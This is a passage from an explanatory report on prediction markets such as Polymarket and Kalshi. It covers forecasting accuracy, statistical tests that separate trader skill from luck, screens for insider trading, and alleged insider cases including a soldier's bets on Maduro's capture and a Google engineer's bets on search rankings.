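| Play-money market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
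| Prediction poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The elite crowds were about 21% more accurate than crowds three times their size. The polls scored slightly better than the markets, but the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the right people therefore mattered much more than choosing between a market and a poll. In the polls, even a simple average of 24 to 28 elite forecasters' answers beat the full crowd of 430. The elite volunteers largely chose their own method or stayed with the one they knew, so the comparison between elite markets and elite polls isn't a true experiment.

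Part of the small gap came from prices that were too close to 50%, the same fault Le found in political contracts. When the researchers moved the elite market's prices away from 50%, by an amount estimated from the previous season, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161.

The markets in this comparison used Hanson's scoring rule. In the previous season, the researchers had randomly assigned volunteers to that design or to an order book, which Kalshi and Polymarket use. The order book was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.245 against 0.211 for the scoring rule, and it did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. This is a reason for concern about prices in the many quiet markets on the big exchanges. It is weaker evidence about the busy ones, because the tournament's order book had a median of 80 traders per question and used no real money.

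Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether polls or markets are better at identifying skilled forecasters, by measuring how well forecasters' ranks in one season predicted their ranks in the next. The correlation was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets. One large bet can decide a trader's rank for the season, whereas a poll limits how much any one question can affect a forecaster's score. Market rankings are therefore a weaker sign of skill, even where nobody has inside information.

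Superforecasters who had qualified as traders in prediction markets were as accurate as those who had qualified in polls when the two groups later competed in the same polls. Only 21 of the new recruits came from markets, though, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

These results undercut the claim that only a market can reward good forecasters, since a prediction poll with modest prizes produced equally good forecasts. They also support part of the case for markets, because a play-money market identified people who went on to forecast well among a large pool of volunteers with degrees.

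### AI forecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI systems would overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In January 2024, AI forecasters running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 had already beaten most human traders in a play-money market, though Asterisk calls those models quite unintelligent by today's standards.

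An AI system can beat most traders and still be less accurate than the market price, so that result doesn't show how AI forecasters compare with Kalshi or Polymarket. But if AI systems become better forecasters than the best people, it will be harder to argue that good forecasts require a crowd with money at stake. An AI forecaster doesn't need uninformed traders to pay for its research, and it can forecast questions that no gambler would bet on.

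Schwarz, whose company sells AI forecasts, expects people to prefer a chatbot even where a market is more accurate, because a chatbot can explain its reasoning, answer follow-up questions and discuss what to do next. He still sees a role for public prices, because many decisions depend on what other people believe, and a number in a newspaper can influence a meeting in a way that a private chat can't.

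### Who uses the answers

An accurate price has no value to the public if nobody outside the market needs it. Schwarz sorted his useful markets by the purpose they might serve, and the four largest groups show where the money goes:

| Possible use | Markets | Trading volume | Subjects that attracted the most money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Wars and other geopolitical conflict |
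| Anticipating policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A US government shutdown, the choice of Fed chair and a TikTok ban (nearly half) |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | US interest rates (85%) |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files (two-thirds) |

He found that demand was clearest for risk monitoring. Energy traders and shipping companies, for example, can use the odds of a war in the Gulf. When President Trump said in June 2025 that he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, but prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and the strikes went ahead. He also thinks the 196 tariff markets produced new and useful information, because businesses had to plan around tariffs that changed from month to month.

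Much of the remaining money goes to questions that already have good forecasts. Futures markets and economists forecast interest rates, and Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi's prices roughly match those forecasts. Schwarz left election results out of the set he considers useful, arguing that polls already give good odds and that hardly anyone would act differently if a party's chance of winning the Senate were 45% rather than 41%.

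Few people traded on questions about COVID-19, where forecasts might have helped most. Kalshi launched in the middle of the pandemic and listed weekly questions about case numbers and vaccination, much as academics had recommended, but each attracted only about $8,000. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price of one contract implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain threshold, which they then did. Schwarz found no sign that any hospital system or health agency used the prices.

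Better accuracy might not have changed that. Metaculus's forecasts are well calibrated, yet Asterisk reports that they have had little effect on institutions in more than ten years. Schwarz himself did benefit from them, cancelling a trip in February 2020 after seeing the forecasts about COVID-19.

Prediction market prices now reach people who never visit an exchange. In January 2026 Dow Jones said that *The Wall Street Journal* and its other titles would start showing Polymarket's odds, according to Fan and colleagues, and an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin suggested watching the odds for early signs of security threats. The prices help a news reader who may only want to know whether a war is likely, but they contain much less information about whether it will start this week, which an intelligence officer also needs to know.

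## Trading records: who makes the money, and is it skill?

A price can be accurate because skilled forecasters, insiders, or both trade on the question. Trading records help tell these cases apart, since they show what each account bought, when, and how much it made.

Polymarket's main exchange records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can download the complete history. Each account is a wallet, which holds digital money and is identified by a string of characters instead of a name. Every contract ends up worth $1 or nothing, so researchers can work out what each wallet gained or lost. Kalshi also publishes its trades and marks which side accepted the other's offer. But Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) note in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that Kalshi doesn't identify accounts, so outsiders can't see whether the same trader keeps winning.

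One person can trade through many wallets, so a wallet's record may not show its owner's skill. Suppose someone opens 128 wallets and bets on seven events. On the first event she buys Yes with half of the wallets and No with the other half, and she splits each half again on every later event. At fair prices she gains nothing overall, but one of her wallets will have a perfect record. People also use several wallets for ordinary reasons such as privacy. Some traders also trade with themselves, because some crypto platforms reward customers for high volume. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate that such trades make up roughly a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume.

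Tracing a wallet to its owner is also hard. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), which studies suspicious betting on Polymarket, explains in *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* that the money trail often ends at a company holding funds for thousands of customers. Only an authority with subpoena power can then find out whose money it was.

### Most of the gains go to a few accounts

The finance researchers Akey, Grégoire, Harvie and Martineau used these records to study who wins and loses on Polymarket. According to The Edge Singapore, they found that around 69% of traders since 2022 had lost money and that the top 1% had captured three-quarters of the profits. *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), written by three of them for Investments & Wealth Review, gives slightly different figures, with about 40% of users in profit and the top 0.1% taking roughly half of all gains.

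The percentages include many people who barely took part. According to The Edge Singapore, two million wallets have traded since early 2025, and nearly half of them ended up within $10 of breaking even.

Such concentrated gains could reflect either skill or luck. InGame reports that the contracts of the top 2% of traders ended up worth 8 to 15 cents more than the traders had paid, while those of the worst performers ended up worth about 15 cents less. It concludes that the winners aren't just lucky. But ranking traders by their results will put good results at the top even if no one has any skill. If 10,000 people each place 100 bets of the same size at 50 cents on coin tosses, the luckiest 2% will win about 62 bets on average, so their contracts will be worth about 12 cents more than they cost.

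### The sign-randomisation test

To separate skill from luck, we need to know how often chance alone would produce a trader's record. *Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, 2026) calculates this for Polymarket using every trade from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the method, called sign randomisation.

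Suppose Fay has bet on five events. She made $60, $40, $50 and $20 on four of them and lost $30 on the other, for a total profit of $140. The test keeps the contract, price, quantity and time of every trade. For each event, a simulated coin toss decides whether Fay stays on her own side or switches to the other. If she switches, a gain becomes an equal loss, and vice versa. All her trades on one event switch together, so a bet that Trump wins and a bet that Harris loses count as one decision. The researchers repeat this process 10,000 times for each account and see how often the random version does at least as well as the real one.

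Five coins can land in 32 ways, and three of those outcomes give Fay $140 or more, so chance would match or beat her record about 9% of the time. The test counts a trader as skilled only if this figure is below 5%, so it counts Fay as lucky. If she kept up the same pattern for 20 events, the figure would fall to 0.13%, and she would pass.

The April 2026 version of the paper sorted accounts as follows:

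| Group | How the account did | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Better than chance can easily explain | 3.14% |
| Market makers | Identified separately, by how they trade | 0.1% |
| Lucky winners | Made a profit that chance could explain | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Made a loss that chance could explain | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | Worse than chance can easily explain | 6.4% |

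The label "lucky" covers everyone who made money without passing the test, including some skilled people. Someone who has bet on a single event can't pass, because the coin picks the side she bet on half the time. Even four wins out of four aren't enough, since the coin would match that record one time in 16. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors consider fewer than ten events too few for a reliable result. An insider who wins one bet and leaves is therefore labeled lucky, and so is a good forecaster who has just started.

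The 3% figure proves little by itself, because about 5% of unskilled traders with long records would also pass by luck. As a stronger test, the researchers split the events at random into two sets, and 44% of the accounts that passed on the first set passed again on the second. Luck alone should give about 5%, and studies find that only about 10% of skilled mutual-fund managers keep that status. To produce a 44% repeat rate, about 41% of the accounts that passed the first time would have to be skilled, even if every skilled trader passed both times. Because the split was random and not by date, it doesn't show that traders who did well in 2024 were still doing well in 2025.

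The test as Nechepurenko describes it can also mistake a betting style for skill. Suppose Gus buys 95-cent contracts on 20 events, and the prices are exactly right. He has a 36% chance of winning all 20 bets, with a profit of 5 cents per contract. If he does, he would pass the test, because random switching would match that record only about once in a million tries. He would have the same 36% chance of passing again on another 20 events. Some of the 44% could be people like Gus who haven't yet had a loss, which would cancel the profit from 19 wins.

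The other findings are harder to explain this way. The skilled accounts' orders predict both the next price change and the final outcome. Macey and Enriques, using a later version of the paper, from June 2026, report that these accounts traded in 78 markets on average. They made prices more accurate in sport, cryptocurrency and elections by analysing public information faster or better, exploiting inconsistent prices, and betting against other traders' biases. The Jerusalem Post reports that they also tend to react first to new information. The rest of the crowd supplies about 70% of the trading volume but very little information. This supports the theory that uninformed traders' losses pay for skilled traders' research.

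Only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, The Jerusalem Post reports, and about 60% of lucky winners later lost money. Lucky winners took 69% of all gains, while skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30%. This weakens the claim that the money goes to people who forecast well. Skilled winners and market makers still earned about four times as much per account as lucky winners, though, and some of the gains classed as luck must have gone to skilled people who traded too little to prove their skill.

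Nechepurenko mainly objects that the test can't show what kind of skill an account has. A bettor who reads injury reports quickly, a program that spots price differences between exchanges, and an official with regular access to secrets could all pass. Sport and politics each made up about 35% of the trading volume and cryptocurrency 19%, and skill in one may have little to do with skill in another.

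### How much of the profit goes to bots?

Some of the biggest winners may make their money by trading well, without forecasting much. A Washington Post analysis that used research by Akey and colleagues found that many of the big winners appeared to be professionals placing thousands or even millions of automated bets (summarised in FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets*, 2026). Akey's co-authors said in an interview that the top traders act as market makers and react fastest to new information, rather than betting on one side.

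Joshua Della Vedova found that automated traders picked the right side only 49.9% of the time but earned $133 million, according to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*. He concludes that their profit comes from patient orders and early positions, and that forecasting ability matters little. More accurate traders didn't earn more, because they usually bought after the price had moved.

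The 49.9% figure is what we would expect from market makers. If a program offers to buy Yes and No at 49 cents each, and other traders accept both offers, it pays 98 cents for a guaranteed dollar and exactly half of its contracts win. But being right half the time doesn't rule out forecasting skill. A trader who pays 10 cents for contracts worth 20 will be wrong four times out of five and still double her money on average, while one who pays 95 cents for contracts worth 94 will nearly always be right and slowly lose money.

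The two views also overlap, because a program can contain a forecast. A program that reads an inflation release and buys within a second uses public information to correct the price, so it counts as a skilled forecaster by our definition. But most people outside the market gain nothing from seeing the right price a second earlier. These figures don't separate profits on slow research from profits on speed, so we can't use them to measure how much money goes to useful forecasting.

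### Why market makers stay despite informed traders

In theory, insiders force market makers to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, or to leave. Bartlett and O'Hara tested this on 41.6 million Kalshi trades, comparing "single-name" markets, which depend on one person or company, with "broad-based" markets on things like inflation, share indexes and the price of Bitcoin. A few insiders may know whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl, but not where the stock market will close tomorrow.

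They measured how far the price moved when buyers outnumbered sellers, or sellers outnumbered buyers, within five-minute periods. Prices moved more in single-name markets, and the changes didn't reverse, which suggests that the orders contained real information. The measure captures all informed trading, including trades by outsiders who did good research.

By the usual theory, this should ruin the market makers. If 20% of the buyers in a market priced at 50 cents know that the event will happen, a market maker who relies on the gap between her buying and selling prices has to charge 10 cents above the midpoint to break even. On Kalshi, market makers charge an average of about 3 cents above it, which is enough to break even only if no more than 6% of buyers are informed.

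Yet the people whose standing offers got accepted made more money in the riskier markets:

| | Single-name markets | Broad-based markets |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers' average profit per contract | 1.91¢ | 0.82¢ |
| Contracts on which market makers won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Share of accepted offers that bought Yes | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| Markets that ended in Yes | 30.9% | 38.4% |

Traders who accept offers like to bet that something will happen, but in single-name markets it usually doesn't. They pay too much for Yes, and market makers profit from the overpayment. Market makers lose 23 cents on a losing contract and gain 16 cents on a winning one, but they win often enough to come out ahead. In a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, for example, fraternity brothers of his stepson reportedly bet against it after a tip that he wouldn't go. Market makers still earned $29,274,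 because other traders had bought so many Yes contracts that ended up worthless.

The subsidy can fail. In January 2026 Kalshi had a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. When an executive said "Warner Brothers", the price of Yes jumped. Traders who knew the rules required the exact phrase bought No for the next 40 minutes. Market makers lost $85,407 during the call. These buyers were skilled forecasters, not insiders, since the rules and the call were both public.

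The profit figures leave out trading fees and assume that market makers hold their contracts until the outcome. Polymarket's public records support this assumption, since market makers there held 92% of their positions to the end in markets decided by a single event. The main comparison also leaves out politics, where the price impact of informed trading falls between those of the two types compared. Many single-name markets are about celebrities or words spoken on earnings calls, so the finding fits the theory that insiders do less harm where people bet for fun, but it is weaker evidence about serious questions.

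### Screens for insiders

Because sign randomisation can't detect people who bet once, Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung looked for them separately. In the April version, they flagged accounts that met all of these conditions:

- The account opened no more than seven days before an event.
- It traded only on that event and stopped once the event resolved.
- It traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit.

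They found 1,950 such accounts, which made about $29 million in total. The median profit was $2,758 and the average was $15,013, so a few large winners made much of that total. Per dollar traded, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders did, according to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*. But the accounts traded on too few events to explain why prices are accurate overall, and Nechepurenko reports that their trading didn't significantly reduce pricing errors.

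The direction of these accounts' trades strongly predicted the outcomes, but the screen largely guarantees this by listing only accounts that made at least $1,000. It leaves out everyone who opened an account, made the same kind of bet and lost. Some newcomers who bet on long shots will meet the profit condition by luck. Nechepurenko adds other innocent explanations. The accounts may belong to people who joined during a famous event, customers chasing promotional rewards, or experienced traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy.

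The list seems to contain at least one real case. Three of the accounts bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the largest account's profit matches, to the dollar, the amount US prosecutors say a soldier made. The screen would still miss an insider who used an old account or split the money among many wallets.

The June version uses stricter criteria, which Macey and Enriques describe as an implausibly good record in markets prone to insider trading, suspicious timing, and purchases made with little regard to price. This reduces the number of suspected insiders to 967 accounts, with 0.2% of the trading volume and 1.3% of the profits, appearing in 6% of markets. The count halved between April and June, so it depends heavily on the definition.

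In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for signs of insider trading. They scored each wallet separately in each market, because an insider may know about only one event. The score combined the bet's size relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the trader's usual bets, its profit, how soon before the event it was placed, and how one-sided the trading was. They flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which had a 69.9% win rate and made about $143 million in profit. By their calculation, that win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

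That comparison exaggerates the evidence, because the screen uses profit as a sign of inside information and so favours winners. The win rate also depends on what the traders paid. Macey and Enriques report, from a fuller version of the study, that 75.03% of the flagged pairs with a known outcome held the winning side, while the prices the traders paid implied that 74.35% would. Most of these traders had bought favourites, which won about as often as their prices implied. If the bets had been independent, chance would typically produce a gap of only a tenth of a percentage point, so the gap of roughly 0.7 points may be real. But many of the wallets bet on the same events, so chance could produce a larger gap.

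Profits are stronger evidence than the win rate, because the larger bets did better. The flagged pairs earned $119 million more than their prices implied. Those with the highest scores beat that benchmark by $171.8 million, and the rest fell short of it by $52.8 million. But a score that includes profit will tend to rank winners above losers even if everybody is guessing. A fairer test would choose suspects by account age, bet size and timing alone, then check whether they won more often than their prices implied.

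Mitts and Ofir also acknowledge that they can't see a trader's other bets. Suppose a trader buys Yes for 28 cents on Polymarket and No for 70 cents on Kalshi. She makes 2 cents before fees whatever happens. If the event happens, her Polymarket wallet shows a 72-cent gain on a 28-cent contract, but her 70-cent loss on Kalshi isn't public. Mitts and Ofir first called the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound" on anomalous profit, but later said, in the version that Macey and Enriques cite, that it neither measures insider trading profits nor sets a minimum for them.

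A different approach looks for leaks in the price itself. In an earlier paper, Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposed an Information Leakage Score:

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 50 cents just before the news and then pays $1, the score is 30/80, or 37.5%, which is the share of the price move that came before the public knew. The score can't distinguish an insider from a good forecaster, and it depends on getting the time of the news right. Nechepurenko tried to calculate it for 18 markets on the US conflict with Iran, but only one met all the requirements. That market was on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30. Its score was 11% when measured up to the first news report, but −33% when measured up to an hour before the official resolution, because the price had fallen between those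 times even though US forces had already entered.

### Long shots on military markets

ACDC selected suspicious bets by their odds rather than by profit, and reported in *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) that 52% of long-shot bets on military markets won. If those bets cost 20 cents on average and the prices were accurate, only 20% should have won. Favourite–longshot bias would make the expected win rate even lower.

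A 52% win rate is strong evidence that some of these bettors knew more than the market, but it doesn't show how many had secret information. A single military strike can settle several contracts with different deadlines, so that everyone who bought them wins. If most of the winning bets come from a few strikes, the win rate reflects only a few independent events. Some of the bettors may also have traded on public reports of troop movements before the price adjusted.

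Others may have copied an insider. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes jumps in trading on military markets around the June 2025 and February 2026 strikes on Iran. In both cases, bots and wallets with a lot of money ("Whales") bought contracts that wallets ACDC suspects of inside knowledge ("Orcas") had bought first.

Copying is plausible because the trades are public and a program can follow a wallet automatically, but the same pattern could arise if all three groups were reacting to the same news and the Orcas were faster. Copying would help explain why suspected insiders move prices so much per dollar, since each dollar they bet may draw in more from their followers. It would also raise the win rate on long shots, because one leak could produce many winning bets.

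A manipulator could exploit the copying by opening a new wallet, placing a large bet on a long shot shortly before a possible strike, and selling to the people who copy the bet. ACDC's co-founder David Szakonyi worries more about military secrets. He argues that if traders can spot insiders' bets and act on them at once, foreign intelligence agencies can too.

### Skilled outsiders or insiders?

The evidence across Polymarket suggests that winners are more likely to be skilled outsiders than insiders. The accounts that passed the sign-randomisation test traded in too many markets for inside knowledge to be a likely explanation. By the June estimate, suspected insiders account for 0.2% of trading volume. Even if the screen missed nine out of every ten dollars that insiders traded, their share would be only 2%.

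But a figure for the whole exchange is a poor guide to the questions on which insiders are most likely to trade. Sport and cryptocurrency accounted for 79% of Polymarket's markets between 2023 and 2025, and politics for only 7.5%. If suspected insiders traded in 6% of all markets, they could have been in a small share of the markets on every subject or a large share of the political ones. ACDC's long-shot figure suggests that military questions are among the worst affected. Nechepurenko found that the publicly documented cases nearly always involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date, the usual form for questions about strikes and invasions.

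Insiders can take much of the profit on a question without making its price a good forecast. According to Mitts and Ofir, six new wallets made about $1.2 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by February 28, 2026. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price still implied only a 17% chance, and that low price made the bet very profitable. The suspicious purchases may have been a better warning than the price, and traders who copy suspected insiders are betting that such purchases are.

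## Case reports: insiders who were caught or suspected

Investigators with subpoenas can often find out who owned a suspicious wallet and what the owner knew. In two US cases, they have published enough detail for readers to follow the bets almost one by one. Neither case has yet reached a jury verdict, so the claims about what the defendants knew and did are still allegations.

### The soldier and the capture of Maduro

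US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before dawn on January 3, 2026. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, helped plan and carry out the raid and bet on it beforehand. On December 8, 2025, he signed an agreement never to reveal classified information about his command's operations in the region. Three days later, Polymarket listed a contract that would pay if Maduro lost power by January 31, even briefly.

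The fullest account of the bets is the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief, and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026), which opened a civil case alongside the criminal one. Van Dyke first tried to open an account at a regulated US exchange and contacted its customer support on three consecutive days, without success. On December 26 he opened one on Polymarket's offshore site instead, using software that disguised his connection, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026). He then bought Yes contracts in growing amounts:

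| Time of purchase (US Eastern) | Contracts bought |
|---|---|
| December 30, evening | 14,600 |
| January 1, evening | 73,700 |
| January 2, morning | 90,300 |
| January 2, 8:30 to 10 pm | More than 250,000 |

He paid an average of 7.4 cents per contract, or $32,538 in all. President Trump announced the capture at 4:21 am on January 3, and within three hours each contract was worth $1. His profit was more than $404,000, over 12 times his stake.

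Published figures differ partly because Van Dyke also bet on three related contracts. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* lists a stake of $33,034 and a profit of $409,881 for all four. *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet* (Fisher, 2026) dates his Polymarket account to months before the mission, but both government documents date it to eight days before the raid.

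Another contract was on whether the United States would invade Venezuela by January 31. Van Dyke sold his Yes contracts at a profit on the day of the raid, and the market later resolved No. Even someone who knew the military plan could not be sure whether a raid would count as an invasion.

Reports of unusual trading appeared in the press and on social media soon after the announcement. The Justice Department says that on January 6 Van Dyke asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed to have lost access to his email. Polymarket had flagged the trades and reported them to the government, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture* (2026). Prosecutors charged him in April, and he pleaded not guilty.

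Van Dyke's trial opened in New York on December 8, 2026. The defense told jurors that he would testify, that he had not used secret information, and that nobody had yet given the order to seize Maduro when he placed the bets. The timing is plausible, because General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the raid that the president gave the order at 10:46 pm on January 2, after the last purchase. But a trader didn't need to know about the final order to profit. Anyone who had seen enough of the preparations to put the chance of a payout at 50% could expect, on average, to multiply his money almost sevenfold by buying at 7.4 cents.

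### The engineer and Google's Year in Search

Each December, Google publishes a list of the people and topics that stood out in that year's searches. Polymarket listed contracts on who would appear on it. Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, allegedly looked up the answers in an internal tool with a banner reading "Google Confidential". According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he used the alias AlphaRaccoon to risk about $2.75 million on related markets between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million.

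Fortune (2026) reports that the Google engineer allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then placed new bets when Google's internal figures showed the singer D4vd ahead. Market prices implied that D4vd had almost no chance. ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer for allegedly using insider info* lists a $5 bet that D4vd would come first, at a price just above zero, and a $381.12 bet that he would make the list.

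The biggest bet ABC57 mentions was $613,000 on No in a contract about the pope. An insider who knows the winner can also bet No on everyone else, which pays less per dollar but may let the insider bet far more. Spagnuolo's profit was about 44% of the money he risked, compared with more than 1,200% for the Maduro bets, but it was three times as large in dollars.

Google released the results on December 4, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Google Employee Charged in Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (2026). Other traders soon pointed out on social media that AlphaRaccoon had won nearly all its bets on the results. A screen for new accounts would have missed AlphaRaccoon, because Spagnuolo had opened the account in May 2024, about 17 months before the bets.

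In May 2026, federal agents in New York arrested a Google engineer accused of insider trading on Polymarket. A judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, and Google put him on leave. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

### Bets on strikes against Iran

In February 2026 Israel's defence ministry, police and domestic security agency, Shin Bet, announced indictments against an army reservist and a civilian. The reservist allegedly learned of military operations through his service, and the two allegedly used the information to bet on Polymarket. Israel's public broadcaster, Kan, had earlier reported on an account that made about $150,000 by betting on Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. The agencies' announcement gave no prices or stakes, so readers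 can't tell from it whether the bets moved the market.

Less is known about who placed the bets on the US strike of February 28, 2026, but much more is known about the bets themselves. The six new wallets that Mitts and Ofir describe made about $1.2 million, and one of them began buying at 17 cents, 71 minutes before the news. After the strike, the blockchain analysis company Bubblemaps used Polymarket's public records to draw attention to the wallets. By late May, Van Dyke and Spagnuolo were the only people US prosecutors had charged that year with insider trading in prediction markets, according to ABC57.

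The owners of the six wallets may have had secret information, but there were also good public reasons to make the bet, since traders already thought a strike that year was likely. Some newcomers would have bet on the nearest date because it paid the most. The 71-minute gap makes that explanation less convincing for one wallet, though the timing could be a coincidence for someone buying on the last day.

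### The Nobel Peace Prize

The Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. Her price on Polymarket was under 4 cents until the night before the October 10 announcement, then rose to about 73 cents within a few hours. Three accounts won roughly $90,000 in total, according to press reports.

The Norwegian Nobel Institute, which assists the committee that awards the prize, opened an investigation and later said a digital break-in was the most likely explanation. No one had been charged by then, and the public doesn't know who placed the bets.

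If the information came from a break-in, the trader would be a thief but would not have abused a position of trust. If the institute published a page too early and the trader found it, the trader would look more like a diligent researcher. If a staff member leaked the information, the trader would be an ordinary insider. The price would have jumped in the same way and been equally reliable in all three cases.

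### A briefing that ended early

In January 2026 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, ended a briefing seconds before it reached 65 minutes. Kalshi had a contract on whether it would last that long, and the price implied a chance of about 98% that it would. Anyone who had bought No at 2 cents made a profit of 49 times their stake. A clip of Leavitt's exit spread online, along with accusations that she had fixed the result.

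The suspicion was reasonable in that a press secretary decides when to leave the room. But Kalshi replied that traders had staked only a few thousand dollars in the whole market, which is a small sum to risk a White House job for. Nobody produced evidence that Leavitt or her staff had placed a bet.

If an exchange lists 1,000 contracts at 98 cents and the prices are right, about 20 of them will fail. Some will fail in the last few seconds, on camera, and people will share those clips but not clips of the other 980.

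### What readers of the price learned

An insider's trades are useful to the public only if they move the price well before the news comes out. The cases differ greatly in how far that happened:

| Event | Suspicious buying began | Earlier price | Price shortly before the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Peace Prize | About 10 hours before | Under 4¢ | About 73¢ |
| Capture of Maduro | 4 days before, in the main contract | Under 13¢ | Under 13¢ three hours before |
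| US strike on Iran | 71 minutes before, for one wallet | 20¢ a week before | 17¢ |

The Nobel market gave ten hours' notice of the prize, as advocates of insider trading would hope, but the notice was of little use to anyone except the press and other bettors.

The price in the Maduro market drifted down over the days when Van Dyke was allegedly buying. It jumped briefly to about 22 cents at 10:42 pm on January 2, less than an hour after his last purchase. It had reached 37.5 cents by the time Trump posted, but people in Caracas had been reporting explosions for hours. Four minutes after the post, it was 95.5 cents. Van Dyke's purchases may have made the price a little higher than it would otherwise have been, but nobody looking at it on the evening of January 2 would have concluded that a raid was under way.

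One reason may be that each quiet day left less time for Maduro to fall before the deadline, so traders had a sensible motive to sell and a lower price looked normal. The Nobel committee, by contrast, had already chosen its winner, so traders who saw sudden heavy buying of an unlikely candidate could guess that somebody had found out.

An onlooker could not have been sure that the Maduro buyer was an insider, but copying the buyer could still have been worthwhile. Suppose the chance of Maduro's removal was 7.4% on public information, and a new wallet buying heavily belonged either to a gambler or to an insider who was certain to be right. Buying at 13 cents would have been profitable on average if there was more than about a 6% chance that the wallet belonged to an insider. At a 50% chance, the contract would have been worth about 54 cents. So either hardly anyone noticed the buying, or those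 who did thought such wallets nearly always belong to gamblers.

The Iran market gave more warning than the fall from 20 to 17 cents suggests, because the deadline was getting closer. If the risk was the same every day, 20 cents with a week to go implied about a 3% chance of a strike on any given day. On the last day, 17 cents implied a 17% chance, more than five times as high. Public signs of an attack could have caused much of that rise, so it can't all be credited to insiders.

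In the Google case, Spagnuolo's early bets allegedly favoured Lamar because Lamar was still ahead in the internal data. Readers who had identified the trader in October and followed his bets would have picked the wrong name. An insider with incomplete information can mislead the people who follow him.

### Harm beyond the losing bettors

Ryan Bourne worried that Venezuela's government could have reacted to the price before the raid. The alleged trades seem to have barely moved the price. A price of 54 cents on the evening of January 2 would have been a better forecast, but it could have got soldiers killed. InGame reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said Van Dyke had put the lives of American service members at risk, which would include Van Dyke's own life, since he took part in the raid, according to Fisher.

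A bet could leak a secret even without moving the price, because foreign intelligence agencies could watch suspicious wallets directly, as ACDC's Szakonyi fears. There is no public evidence that Venezuela or Iran noticed any of these bets.

Betting can also distort insiders' judgement. Van Dyke's contracts would have been worthless if commanders had postponed the raid beyond January 31. A planner with that much money at stake has a reason to play down bad weather or a gap in the intelligence. Nobody has alleged that Van Dyke did so.

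In the Nobel case, Machado, the winner, was living in hiding in Venezuela, and drawing attention to her before she was ready could have endangered her. Google's list was a publicity event with little commercial value as a secret, but a company that can't trust engineers with an internal tool has to restrict access, which makes work harder for everyone who would never have misused it.

O'Boyle (2026), in *After DOJ Charged First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*, asks whether people who bet on Maduro staying in power will get their money back. The CFTC has asked the court to order repayment to everyone whose losses Van Dyke caused. Those losses may be hard to identify, because many of the people who sold to him at 7 cents were already offering to sell at that price and might have sold to somebody else and lost the same amount.

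### What the cases can't show

We can't estimate how common insider trading is from these cases, because the traders drew attention by doing things a careful insider would avoid. Van Dyke allegedly used a new account to bet on a single subject and then moved the winnings to a bank account in his own name. AlphaRaccoon won so consistently that strangers noticed. An insider who made $2,000 from an old account, on a question that no newspaper covered, would probably have gone unnoticed.

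The events were also famous, so many people looked for suspicious trades afterwards. This made them more likely to find both real insiders and innocent people who had guessed well. Outside estimates range from hundreds to thousands of suspicious accounts, depending on the definition, while US prosecutors had charged two people by late May. The gap could mean that most insiders go uncharged or that most suspects are innocent.

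Every case here also involves a winning bet. An insider who buys contracts on a raid loses his stake if commanders cancel it. He has still breached a confidence and given anyone watching the market a reason to expect an attack, but nobody searches losing accounts for insiders.

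## Observed manipulation: changing the event, the source or the settlement

A trader who moves a price with a very large bet may have no secret information. He may want to mislead people who read the price, or he may think the price is wrong. Researchers have deliberately moved prices to see how long the effect lasts, but when the trader is a stranger, others have to infer his motive from the trades.

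### The trader who backed Romney

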